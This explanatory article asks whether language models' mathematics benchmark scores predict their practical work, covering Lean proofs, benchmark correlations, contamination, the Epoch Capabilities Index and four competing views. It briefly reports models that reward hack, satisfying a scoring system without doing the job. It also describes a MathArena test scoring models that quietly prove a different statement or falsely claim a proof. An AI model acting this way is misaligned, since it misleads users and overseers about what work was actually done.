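# Whether formal mathematical reasoning ability predicts the practical capability of language models

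## What counts as formal mathematical skill, practical capability and prediction

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage. Developers then train it further to answer questions, write code and operate other software. Developers and outside testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many of the best-known benchmarks are mathematical. Mathematics offers problems of almost any difficulty, and a program can often check the answers, so a test costs little to run and its results leave little room for dispute. Investors, forecasters and regulators treat the scores as a sign of how well a model will write software, analyse data or do office work.

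Whether a model's score on a mathematics benchmark predicts its practical capability depends on which mathematics the benchmark contains, which work the reader cares about, and what "predict" means. All three vary more than the usual leaderboards suggest.

### Kinds of mathematical skill

Formal mathematics is mathematics written in a language that lets a computer check every step. The language most mathematicians now use for this is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. In Lean a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of the word, and a proof is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the type it ought to have. The Lean project's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, begins with theorems about this size:

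```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The first line states the theorem: if p and q are propositions and h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" holds. The second line is the proof. `And.right h` extracts the proof of q from h, `And.left h` extracts the proof of p, and `And.intro` joins them with q first. If p came first, the second line would prove "p and q" instead of "q and p", and Lean would reject it. A person only has to judge whether the first line expresses the intended theorem.

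This certainty takes a lot of work to obtain. A mathematician writing for colleagues can cite a known theorem in half a sentence, but a Lean proof can use the theorem only if somebody has already proved it in Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The ordinary proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because Lean's standard library lacked one deep result on which the proof relied. Epoch AI is a research organisation that measures AI progress, and its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark consists of 68 open Erdős problems. A model must produce a Lean proof or disproof of each one within $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. In the first run, four of the five models solved nothing and the fifth solved two. A low score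 is hard to interpret, because the model may have lacked the mathematical idea or may have had it and run out of money or time while writing it in Lean.

Most published scores come from informal mathematics, which means problems stated in ordinary language and usually graded on the final answer alone. The classic source is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. FrontierMath, also from Epoch AI, is much harder. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model may reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns the answer. There are 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in the research-level Tier 4, and a typical problem would take a specialist several hours. Yang-Hui He (2026), who contributed to Tier 4, recalls in *Calabi-Yau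 at 50* that contributors had to give each problem a single exact answer of some twenty digits or more. Such answers can be graded without reading a proof and are almost impossible to guess.

A correct final answer does not show how the model reached it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises this doubt about final-answer datasets, since memory, pattern-matching or a shortcut can also produce a correct number. There was good evidence for this doubt in the models of 2025. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on new contests within days of the event. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four final-answer contests. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where human graders marked complete proofs, it scored 38%, even after picking the best of its 32 attempts at each problem. The gap has since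 shrunk, as current models also do well on olympiad proofs.

Logic puzzles form a third family. They need almost no mathematical knowledge, only careful deduction. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 grid puzzles of the "who lives in which house" sort. In their small worked example there are three houses, whose occupants are Eric, Peter and Arnold. One drinks milk, one water and one tea; one cooks, one gardens and one takes photographs. The clues are these:

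- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has somebody to the left, so cannot be in house 1, and the last clue rules out house 2. So Eric is in house 3 and the cook is in house 2. Arnold must then be in house 2, which leaves Peter in house 1 with the tea. Peter cannot be the photographer, so he is the gardener and Eric is the photographer.

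With N houses and M attributes there are (N!)^M possible grids, which comes to 216 in this example and about 10^17 in the largest puzzles, which have six houses and six attributes. The researchers can therefore raise the difficulty in measured steps without changing the knowledge required. In early 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o1, solved 81% of all the puzzles but only 42.5% of those in the largest size class. Those scores are now out of date, but the design is still useful for separating deduction from learning.

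Models do not always rank the same on these skills, even within mathematics. MathArena has grown since 2025 into a platform that draws its questions from recent research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes its three current tests, which cover final answers, Lean proofs, and false statements that the model is asked to try to prove. On the false-statement test, a model earns three points for pointing out that the statement is false, two for admitting failure or openly changing the statement, one for quietly proving something else, and none for claiming a proof. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%, and no model with downloadable weights has beaten that. GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest overall score on the platform, but Claude Opus 5.5 leads on the Lean proofs, perhaps because it is better at programming. The false-statement test is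 probably the closest of the three to what an employer would care about, because it measures whether a model admits that a job is not done.

### Measures of practical capability

Practical capability here means how well a model completes tasks that people do for their own sake. A standard measure until early 2026 was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a report, then changes the code to fix the problem. The fix counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 and stopped using it eighteen months later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, which contains 1,865 tasks from 41 professional code repositories, according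 to the technology blog devtake.

Other benchmarks test work further from coding. In OSWorld, a model uses a desktop computer's screen, mouse and keyboard to do tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and a script checks the result. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, collects tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or producing an engineering drawing. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses whole freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work.

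METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead reports capability as a length of time. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete many tasks, mostly in software, and run the models on the same tasks. They fit a curve of each model's success rate against human working time. The "time horizon" is the task length at which that curve passes a chosen success rate, usually 50%. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model works.

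Programs grade FrontierMath, SWE-bench and OSWorld, while people grade GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. If mathematics scores correlate more strongly with scores on SWE-bench and OSWorld than with scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, this may be because developers can train models most easily on work that a program can check, and it may have little to do with mathematics itself.

### Three meanings of "predict"

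The claim that mathematical ability predicts practical capability can mean three things. It can mean that, among models compared at one date, those better at mathematics are also better at practical work. Someone using mathematical ability to choose between products needs this to be true. It can also mean that progress in mathematics comes before progress elsewhere, so that a forecaster can use it as an early warning. Or it can mean that training a model on mathematics improves its other skills. Only an experiment can properly settle this causal claim. Researchers train a copy of a model on mathematics, then compare it with the original or with a copy trained on something else.

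These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true while another is false. The following example uses invented scores, in per cent, for models from developers A, B and C, which each release one model a year.

| Model | Year 1 maths | Year 1 office work | Year 2 maths | Year 2 office work | Year 3 maths | Year 3 office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 10 | 65 | 16 | 92 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 60 | 18 | 88 | 55 |
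| C | 15 | 15 | 55 | 20 | 84 | 60 |
| C, after extra training on mathematics | | | | | 93 | 60 |

The mathematics scores in the table help a forecaster predict office work over time. Every developer's mathematics score jumps by 40 points in year 2, and the large jump in office work follows in year 3. But a buyer who chose the developer with the highest mathematics score would get the worst one for office work, because in every year A scores highest in mathematics and lowest in office work, while C is the reverse. The causal claim also fails, since the extra training in the bottom row raises C's mathematics score from 84 to 93 without changing its office work score. Something else, such as larger models or more computing power, must have raised both scores over the three years.

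The usual summary of such a table is a correlation, and for benchmarks often Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores and compares only the order of the models. One ranks the n models on each test, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The result is 1 when the two orders agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. In year 3 of the table the differences are 2, 0 and 2, so Σd² is 8 and ρ is 1 − 48/24 = −1. Pooling the first three rows across all three years, as if they were nine separate models, raises Σd² to 24 and ρ to 1 − 144/720 = 0.8. This higher correlation arises only because later models are better at everything. Using mathematics to choose a model would lead to the worst choice every year, even though a correlation of 0.8 looks like strong support for doing so.

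Correlations from real data need the same care. Balunovic and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.8 between AIME and two harder university-run contests, and concluded that one contest represents similar contests well. Dekoninck and colleagues report a Pearson correlation, calculated from the scores themselves, of 0.95 between their final-answer questions and FrontierMath Tier 4 across 28 models. Both results compare one mathematics test with another, and the 28 models almost certainly span more than one generation.

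### Saturation, contamination and faulty questions

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's general capability to its expected score. The curve is flat at both ends, so models of widely different capability get nearly the same score near 0% or 100%, and their ranking depends largely on chance. On the four final-answer contests of 2025, the top three models scored 91.3%, 90.6% and 90.4%, each with a margin of about 2.5 points, and Balunovic and colleagues could only place the leader between first and fourth. A rank correlation computed from such an order includes these chance differences, so saturation tends to hide a relationship that exists.

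Contamination means that test questions, or close relatives of them, were in a model's training data. In the standard demonstration, now dated, Balunovic and colleagues compared each model's score on AIME 2024, which had been online for a year, with its score on the new AIME 2025. Because one paper might have been easier than the other, they adjusted for difficulty by matching the scores that put human contestants at the same percentile in each year. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 paper than this adjustment implied, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller on a less famous contest, the Harvard–MIT tournament. Even a new paper can contain problems that are not new, as the team found eight AIME 2025 problems online in similar form, though mostly easy ones.

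The two common defences both have drawbacks. MathArena replaces its questions, monthly for the final-answer test, but this is laborious and makes scores from different editions harder to compare. FrontierMath keeps nearly all its problems private, so outsiders cannot inspect them, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset.

Faulty questions also distort scores. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, so older scores are not directly comparable with newer ones. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of those, the tests rejected working solutions. These faulty problems made up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so the best scores were already close to the highest that a model could be expected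 to reach without having seen the solutions. OpenAI also concluded that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. Contamination of both mathematics and coding tests makes it especially hard to judge whether one skill predicts the other, because a developer who trains on both tests will produce a correlation between their scores even if the skills are unrelated.

### AI mathematics in December 2026

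Top scores on mathematics benchmarks have risen quickly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, by Yang-Hui He's account, scores were indistinguishable from zero in April 2025, the best was about 10% that October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable reached 90% by the summer of 2026. MathArena has retired its contest benchmarks. The interesting tests now are problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all 68 problems in its Lean benchmark were open in August 2026 and that 17 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

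That release, on 6 October, contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI had not translated all of the papers into Lean, and He reports that mathematicians have found both Fields Medal-level work and false claims in them. A Lean proof removes most of that uncertainty. An internal Claude model proved in a paper of about 120 pages that the six-dimensional sphere admits a complex structure, a question about eighty years old, and then translated the whole proof into Lean. In September, it was announced that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A Lean version followed, but a committee still has to confirm the result, and He expects that to take more than a year. Also in September, Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, a job that human experts had expected to take them years.

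Ordinary mathematicians are also using AI more. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

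## Four views of what mathematical scores say about practical ability

Newer language models score higher than older ones in mathematics and on most other benchmarks. Observers agree on this but explain it differently, and each explanation implies a different use for a mathematics score. One view is that a single underlying ability drives all the scores, so a mathematics test indirectly measures practical capability. A second is that developers improve each skill separately, so the test measures little besides mathematics and the developer's budget. A third is that mathematics is an early case of a change that will reach other fields later. A fourth is that a model's mathematical failures expose a weakness that will also harm its practical work.

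### The deep view: one ability behind every score

The terms "deep" and "contingent" come from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a late-2025 essay by Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team. In a deep world, a single ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything.

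Applying this to mathematics requires two further premises. Mathematical problems must draw mainly on the shared ability rather than on tricks peculiar to mathematics, and the benchmark must be free of contamination and saturation. If both hold, mathematics is about the best proxy available, because its tests are cheap and adjustable. A law firm might even learn more about a model's legal work from FrontierMath than from a small, noisy test of contract drafting.

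The statistical case rests on a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Burnham's first component accounted for about half of the variation, and every other component accounted for much less. Every benchmark had a positive weight in the first component, and the weights were similar for a mock AIME, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

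The nature of the shared ability is an open question. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Burnham compares it to IQ in humans and mentions two possible leads. The first is that the logarithm of METR's time horizons correlated closely with the Epoch Capabilities Index until the time horizons saturated. The second is that gains on the index may come largely from models' ability to reason coherently over longer texts. This would explain why mathematical and practical ability tend to occur together, since a long proof and a long programming job both fail if the model stops reasoning coherently halfway through.

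Results on tasks that developers are unlikely to have trained on support the deep view better than the statistics do. Epoch AI tests models on puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret, and scores have still risen. It also runs MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. Models do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Both results show flexibility, but MirrorCode tests only programming, and Burnham thinks it much less clear how far models generalise to tasks whose results are hard to check.

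### The contingent view: many abilities, each paid for

In a contingent world, models have many independent abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one, perhaps by buying different training data. Customers want a model that can do everything, so developers do all of this work, and every new release improves on every ability. There is a precedent for such independence in DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players but could do nothing else.

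A simplified model shows why benchmark tables cannot easily tell the two worlds apart. Suppose the scores depend on ability as follows:

- Deep world: mathematics = a × g, office work = b × g
- Contingent world: mathematics = a × x, office work = b × y

Here g is the shared ability, x and y are separate skills, and a and b reflect how hard the two tests are. If every developer raises x and y at the same pace, x equals y for every model, and the scores are the same whether the tests measure one shared ability or two separate skills. A principal component analysis would find one dominant dimension in both cases. The scores differ only when someone changes x without changing y.

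Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent view, partly because benchmark scores reflect developers' priorities. The second-largest component in Burnham's analysis gave high weights to agentic benchmarks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

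Burnham acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because the component was only borderline significant. Claude models have also since become some of the best at mathematics. Anthropic may have spent money on improving their mathematics specifically, or their mathematics may have improved because a general ability did, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Burnham gives more weight to the money that developers spend on training data for particular industries. They would have less reason to buy this data if skills learned elsewhere carried over to those industries, although they might buy it and benefit from generalisation as well.

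The contingent view is compatible with continued progress. Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can add to training. But developers must pay for every gain on every benchmark, so broad progress continues only while revenue and investment do. On this view, a mathematics score remains a usable proxy for practical ability as long as developers divide their effort in similar ways, but it misleads when one of them specialises. Burnham suggests that the makers of open-weight models, who have less money, may be concentrating on a few central fields such as coding and neglecting many others that matter economically.

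One test is whether scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual follow the general dimension, but outsiders cannot tell what is unusual for a model because they do not know what is in its training data. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Burnham proposes keeping two benchmarks hidden, one of dull temporary office work and one of video games, and watching whether models improve on both at once. Even then, a developer might happen to have bought training material that resembled one of them. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski worries, more basically, that generalisation may have many dimensions, in which case skill at a new video game would be a poor predictor of skill at routine administration.

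### The mathematics-first view: fields follow in the order in which answers can be checked

The third view is that progress in mathematics is a preview of progress in AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that models advanced so quickly in mathematics because a machine can check the results, and that AI research is similar enough to advance the same way soon.

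The argument depends on how developers now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rewards the successful attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. This works best when scoring is cheap and accurate. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, put the point as a law in July 2025: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Wei lists five favourable conditions:

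- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at the same time.
- The check follows the true quality of the solution closely.
- Solutions can be ranked by degree, not just passed or failed.

A problem in Lean meets the first and fourth conditions almost perfectly, as long as the formal statement expresses what its author intended. Each problem is usually scored pass or fail, but Wei notes that averaging over many problems gives a graded signal. An essay meets several of the conditions poorly, since checking all its facts can take longer than writing it. Some tasks fall in between and can be made easier to check. Code, for example, is tedious to check by reading but quick to check once somebody has written good tests.

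Wei also observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions. This weakens the statistical case for the deep view, since the scores may rise together only because developers find checkable tasks easiest to train on.

Patel's argument needs two more premises to extend from mathematics to everything else. The first is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models excel, because it rewards persistence and linking ideas from neighbouring areas. It also has measurable goals, such as how accurately a model predicts text it has not seen, which a computer can score automatically. The second premise is that better learning methods spread. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also worked for images. As Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections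 to recursive self-improvement*, developers first worked out how to train reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, then found them useful in many other fields. An AI that was good at AI research could therefore bring improvements to fields in which nobody had trained it directly. Patel expects this to produce AI better than human experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation, in a debate that Patel (2026) introduced in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

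Patel argues that the training method is general, but that the model it produces can remain narrow. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem and still cannot do a video editor's job, and that current models are worse than people at almost everything. Someone can therefore accept Patel's argument and still ignore mathematics scores when choosing a model for office work today.

The philosopher Toby Ord raises a serious objection to inferring ability in AI research from ability in mathematics. He points out that current systems prove things but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel accepts this but replies that it matters less in AI research, where a developer mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model and does not need a theory of why. This reply is fair for existing methods, but searching for better recipes may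 not be enough if further progress requires a new idea.

The other objection, which Cindy Wu posted on X, is that most of the work of building general AI is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model cannot game. Patel answers with examples of suitable measures, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also funded a study of training data released between 2019 and 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better model designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which did not require experts in every subject. This is evidence against the assumption that each new skill needs its own expensive data, but it is weaker evidence about the later training for particular kinds of work, for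 which developers are buying specialised material.

### The missing-ability view: formal failures as a sign of practical ones

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, bases his view on their mistakes. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a model that still got about 15% of five-digit multiplications wrong after training on 50 million arithmetic examples. It did worse as the numbers grew longer and the examples covered a smaller share of the possibilities. Multiplication should have been an ideal subject for the model, because it has one exact rule, every answer can be checked, and the researchers could generate as many examples as they liked. Marcus concluded that the model was judging by similarity to the examples and had never learned the rule.

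The argument extends to practical work because calculating a tax bill or applying a contract clause also means applying a rule to a case that may look unlike earlier ones. If a model cannot learn a rule from abundant, perfectly clean data, there is little reason to trust it with rules that it must learn from messier material. Marcus therefore held that people should never trust "pure" language models, though a hybrid of a language model and other software might work. The idea goes back at least to the early 1990s, when Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that children learn irregular past tenses partly by similarity but regular ones by an abstract rule, which the neural networks of the time could not represent.

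Marcus made a similar case in June 2025 with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With eight discs, the shortest solution takes 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves, all of which follow from a short rule. *A knockout blow for LLMs?* argued that systems that could not solve this puzzle were not going to solve physics. One reply, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, reproduced some of the underlying results but disputed the sweeping conclusions that Marcus and others had drawn from them.

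The original argument became harder to sustain in 2026, because models that settle famous open problems clearly do not lack formal ability in any simple sense. Marcus now questions how far the success extends. Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate, so the results might be a step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not work outside mathematics. After the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, Marcus (2026) called the result amazing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months.

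The older and newer positions are consistent, since reliable formal reasoning could be necessary for practical work without being sufficient. In that case, a low score is a sign that a model will fail at practical work, but a high score is only weak evidence that it will succeed. Marcus can also say that a language model working with Lean is the kind of hybrid that the 2023 essay allowed for. But this defends the claim about pure language models by making it less relevant, since the products people use at work can also call on calculators, program code and other tools.

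In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Jay Kruer (2026) makes a newer version of the criticism while accepting the mathematical successes. Kruer thinks that models generalise well only to tasks very close to those in their training. After a small change to a familiar task, they may fail outright or reward hack, satisfying the scoring system without doing the job. The remedy is a rigorous specification of what the job requires. In pure mathematics this takes almost no extra work, because the theorem is already a precise statement that mathematicians have examined for decades, and the Lean checker was built to be hard to fool.

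Most work outside mathematics starts without an exact specification. Few people understand both a field and how to write exact specifications for it, and writing one can take more effort than doing the job from an informal description. Kruer cites processor design, where the engineers who specify and validate a chip typically outnumber its designers by about three to one. Requirements also change as people discover things during the work. On this account, a solved Millennium Prize problem shows the best that models can do under ideal conditions, and people should not expect the same performance in an ordinary office. Kruer points out that software firms still employ weak programmers who would score far below the models on current benchmarks.

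### Which views are compatible

The deep and contingent views conflict only in their pure forms. Skills could share a common ability and also respond to separate investment, so the question is how much each contributes.

The contingent view and the mathematics-first view are compatible. Suppose that one point of improvement costs $1 million in mathematics, $2 million in coding and $10 million in office work, because the results are increasingly hard to check. A developer that spends $20 million on each before every release gains 20 points in mathematics, 10 in coding and 2 in office work. The three scores are perfectly correlated and mathematics rises fastest, even though improving one skill does not improve another. If somebody then finds a cheaper way to check office work and the cost per point falls to $2 million, office work will improve as fast as coding.

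Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described much the same mechanism in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He argued that models can practise a task if they can restart it, attempt it many times efficiently and receive an automatic reward. For other tasks, he wrote, developers must hope that the models generalise or fall back on training them to imitate people. The result is jaggedness, meaning that a model can be expert at one task and poor at another that people find no harder. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach's account of a later talk, gives the example of models that excel at mathematics and code but give foolish advice on whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash.

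The deep view can also be consistent with models doing well at mathematics first, but for a different reason. If one ability determines performance on both mathematics and office work, and office work requires more of it, models will reach a high standard in mathematics earlier. The lag in office work would then depend on how difficult the work is, and making the work easier to check would not by itself shorten the lag.

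Marcus's original argument has a surprising amount in common with the deep view. Errors in multiplication are evidence about how a model will handle contracts only if both tasks depend on the same ability, in this case learning and applying abstract rules. If the contingent view were entirely right, poor multiplication would show only that nobody had paid to fix it. Kruer is closer to the contingent view and agrees with Patel that checkable tasks come first. They disagree about how much valuable work anyone can make checkable at an acceptable price.

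### Points in dispute

The views suggest different answers to four questions that evidence can address. The last column of the table combines Marcus's original argument with the later doubts about success in mathematics.

| Question | Deep | Contingent | Mathematics-first | Missing ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do models of the same date rank alike in mathematics and practical work? | Yes, apart from noise | Only if developers divide their effort alike | Not necessarily | Weak formal reasoners should do badly at work, but strong ones may too |
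| Does training on mathematics improve practical skills? | Yes, widely | Only closely related ones | Perhaps little, but better training methods carry over | Only if the model learns general rules |
| Can one skill occur without the other? | Not by a wide margin | Yes, in either direction | Yes, mathematics can be ahead for a time | Mathematics without practical skill, but not the reverse |
| Are the lags between fields regular? | They depend on difficulty | They depend on spending | They depend on how easily results can be checked | No particular pattern |

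The example of the invented developers A, B and C showed why a fair comparison needs models of the same date. Among real models, the leader in mathematics does not always lead in practical work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on versions of Epoch's index built from a single subject. GPT-6 Astra has the record in mathematics, at 170, but scores 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. Supporters of the deep view expect some noise, so a three-point difference would not trouble them. They would have more reason for doubt if the rankings in the two subjects had little in common across many models released at about the same time.

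When an experiment trains a model on mathematics and tests it on another skill, the choice of that skill largely determines what the results can show. A gain in coding fits nearly every view, because coding and mathematics both involve long chains of exact steps and have checkable answers. The deep view holds only if the training also improves work unlike mathematics, such as writing a useful memo. Patel's argument could hold without those gains, because it relies on researchers applying a successful training method to new material.

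It is also hard to show that a model has one skill without the other. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own employees. A supporter of the deep view can reply that the work was harder than the benchmarks. That reply fails if people find the practical task easier than the mathematics, if the model had all the information and tools it needed, and if newer models with better mathematics scores keep failing in the same way. Conversely, a model that is dependable at complicated work but poor at formal reasoning would refute Marcus's original argument.

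For forecasters, the most important question is probably whether the lags between fields are regular. If coding followed mathematics by about a year and legal work followed coding by another year or two, a breakthrough in mathematics would give rough dates for the others. The mathematics-first view is better suited to predicting the order than the dates, because fields become checkable when somebody writes the tests, collects the answers or agrees on a marking scheme. That could happen faster in a field with rich customers than in one without them. If Kruer is right about the cost of specifications, some fields may not follow mathematics until models can learn with much less exact checking.

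## How closely mathematical and practical scores move together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI computed Spearman's rank correlation for every pair among 17 benchmarks, chosen so that each pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. The subject of the benchmarks made surprisingly little difference. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. One sentence in Epoch AI's write-up reverses these last two figures.

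If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that, of two models, the one that scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other about 75% of the time. At a correlation of 0.79 this rises to about 80%, and with no relationship it would be 50%. A mathematics score is therefore informative, but someone who used it to choose between two models for another kind of task would still choose the worse one about one time in four.

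The correlation between mathematical scores and practical work is probably even lower than 0.68. That figure covers every pairing of different categories, including reasoning with coding, and none of the categories consists of office work. Some of the samples are also tiny. Among five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9, and swapping another two lowers it to 0.8. In the smallest comparisons, a single swap could account for the whole gap between 0.79 and 0.68.

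### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

This agreement is Epoch AI's reason for combining benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The difficulty is that few models have taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their solution was to give each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and to assume that

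score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. The fitted capabilities of GPT-5 and GPT-4o were 2.65 and 1.77. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.2 and slope 4, GPT-5 would score σ(1.8), or 86%, and GPT-4o would score σ(−1.72), or 15%.

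In reality the scores are known and everything else is unknown, so the calculation runs in the other direction:

1. Drop every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.
2. Start with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1.
3. Adjust all these numbers together until the squared differences between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.
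4. Fix the scale. Adding the same amount to every C and D changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

For its published index, Epoch AI linearly rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The method can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

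The formula assumes that one number describes a model, so a good fit is only indirect evidence that one ability exists. The fit is fairly good. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, meaning that the predictions account for about 81% of the variation between models. The average is 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

Using the ECI to judge mathematics tests is also somewhat circular, because the index includes mathematics tests. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its component benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Adding several more mathematics contests would therefore pull the index towards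 mathematics and make mathematics appear to be a better measure of general capability.

### The first principal component

The first component in a principal component analysis is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks. The method doesn't require a formula for how scores depend on ability.

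The share of variation that the first principal component accounts for can make test scores look more closely related than their correlation does. Suppose mathematics scores M and office work scores P each have variance 1, and their correlation r is positive. Then (M + P)/√2 has variance 1 + r and (M − P)/√2 has variance 1 − r. The first component is therefore (M + P)/√2, which accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the total variation. If r is 0.68, this share is 84%, but even two uncorrelated tests would give 50%. With k tests whose average correlation is r, the first component accounts for at least (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation.

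In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component took about half of the variation and had these weights, among others:

| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.30 |
| Aider polyglot (code editing) | 0.29 |
| Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 0.25 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.23 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 0.19 |

The lower weight of Tier 4 is probably weak evidence about research mathematics, because nearly all models scored close to zero on it in 2025. A test on which all models score about the same cannot contribute much to any component.

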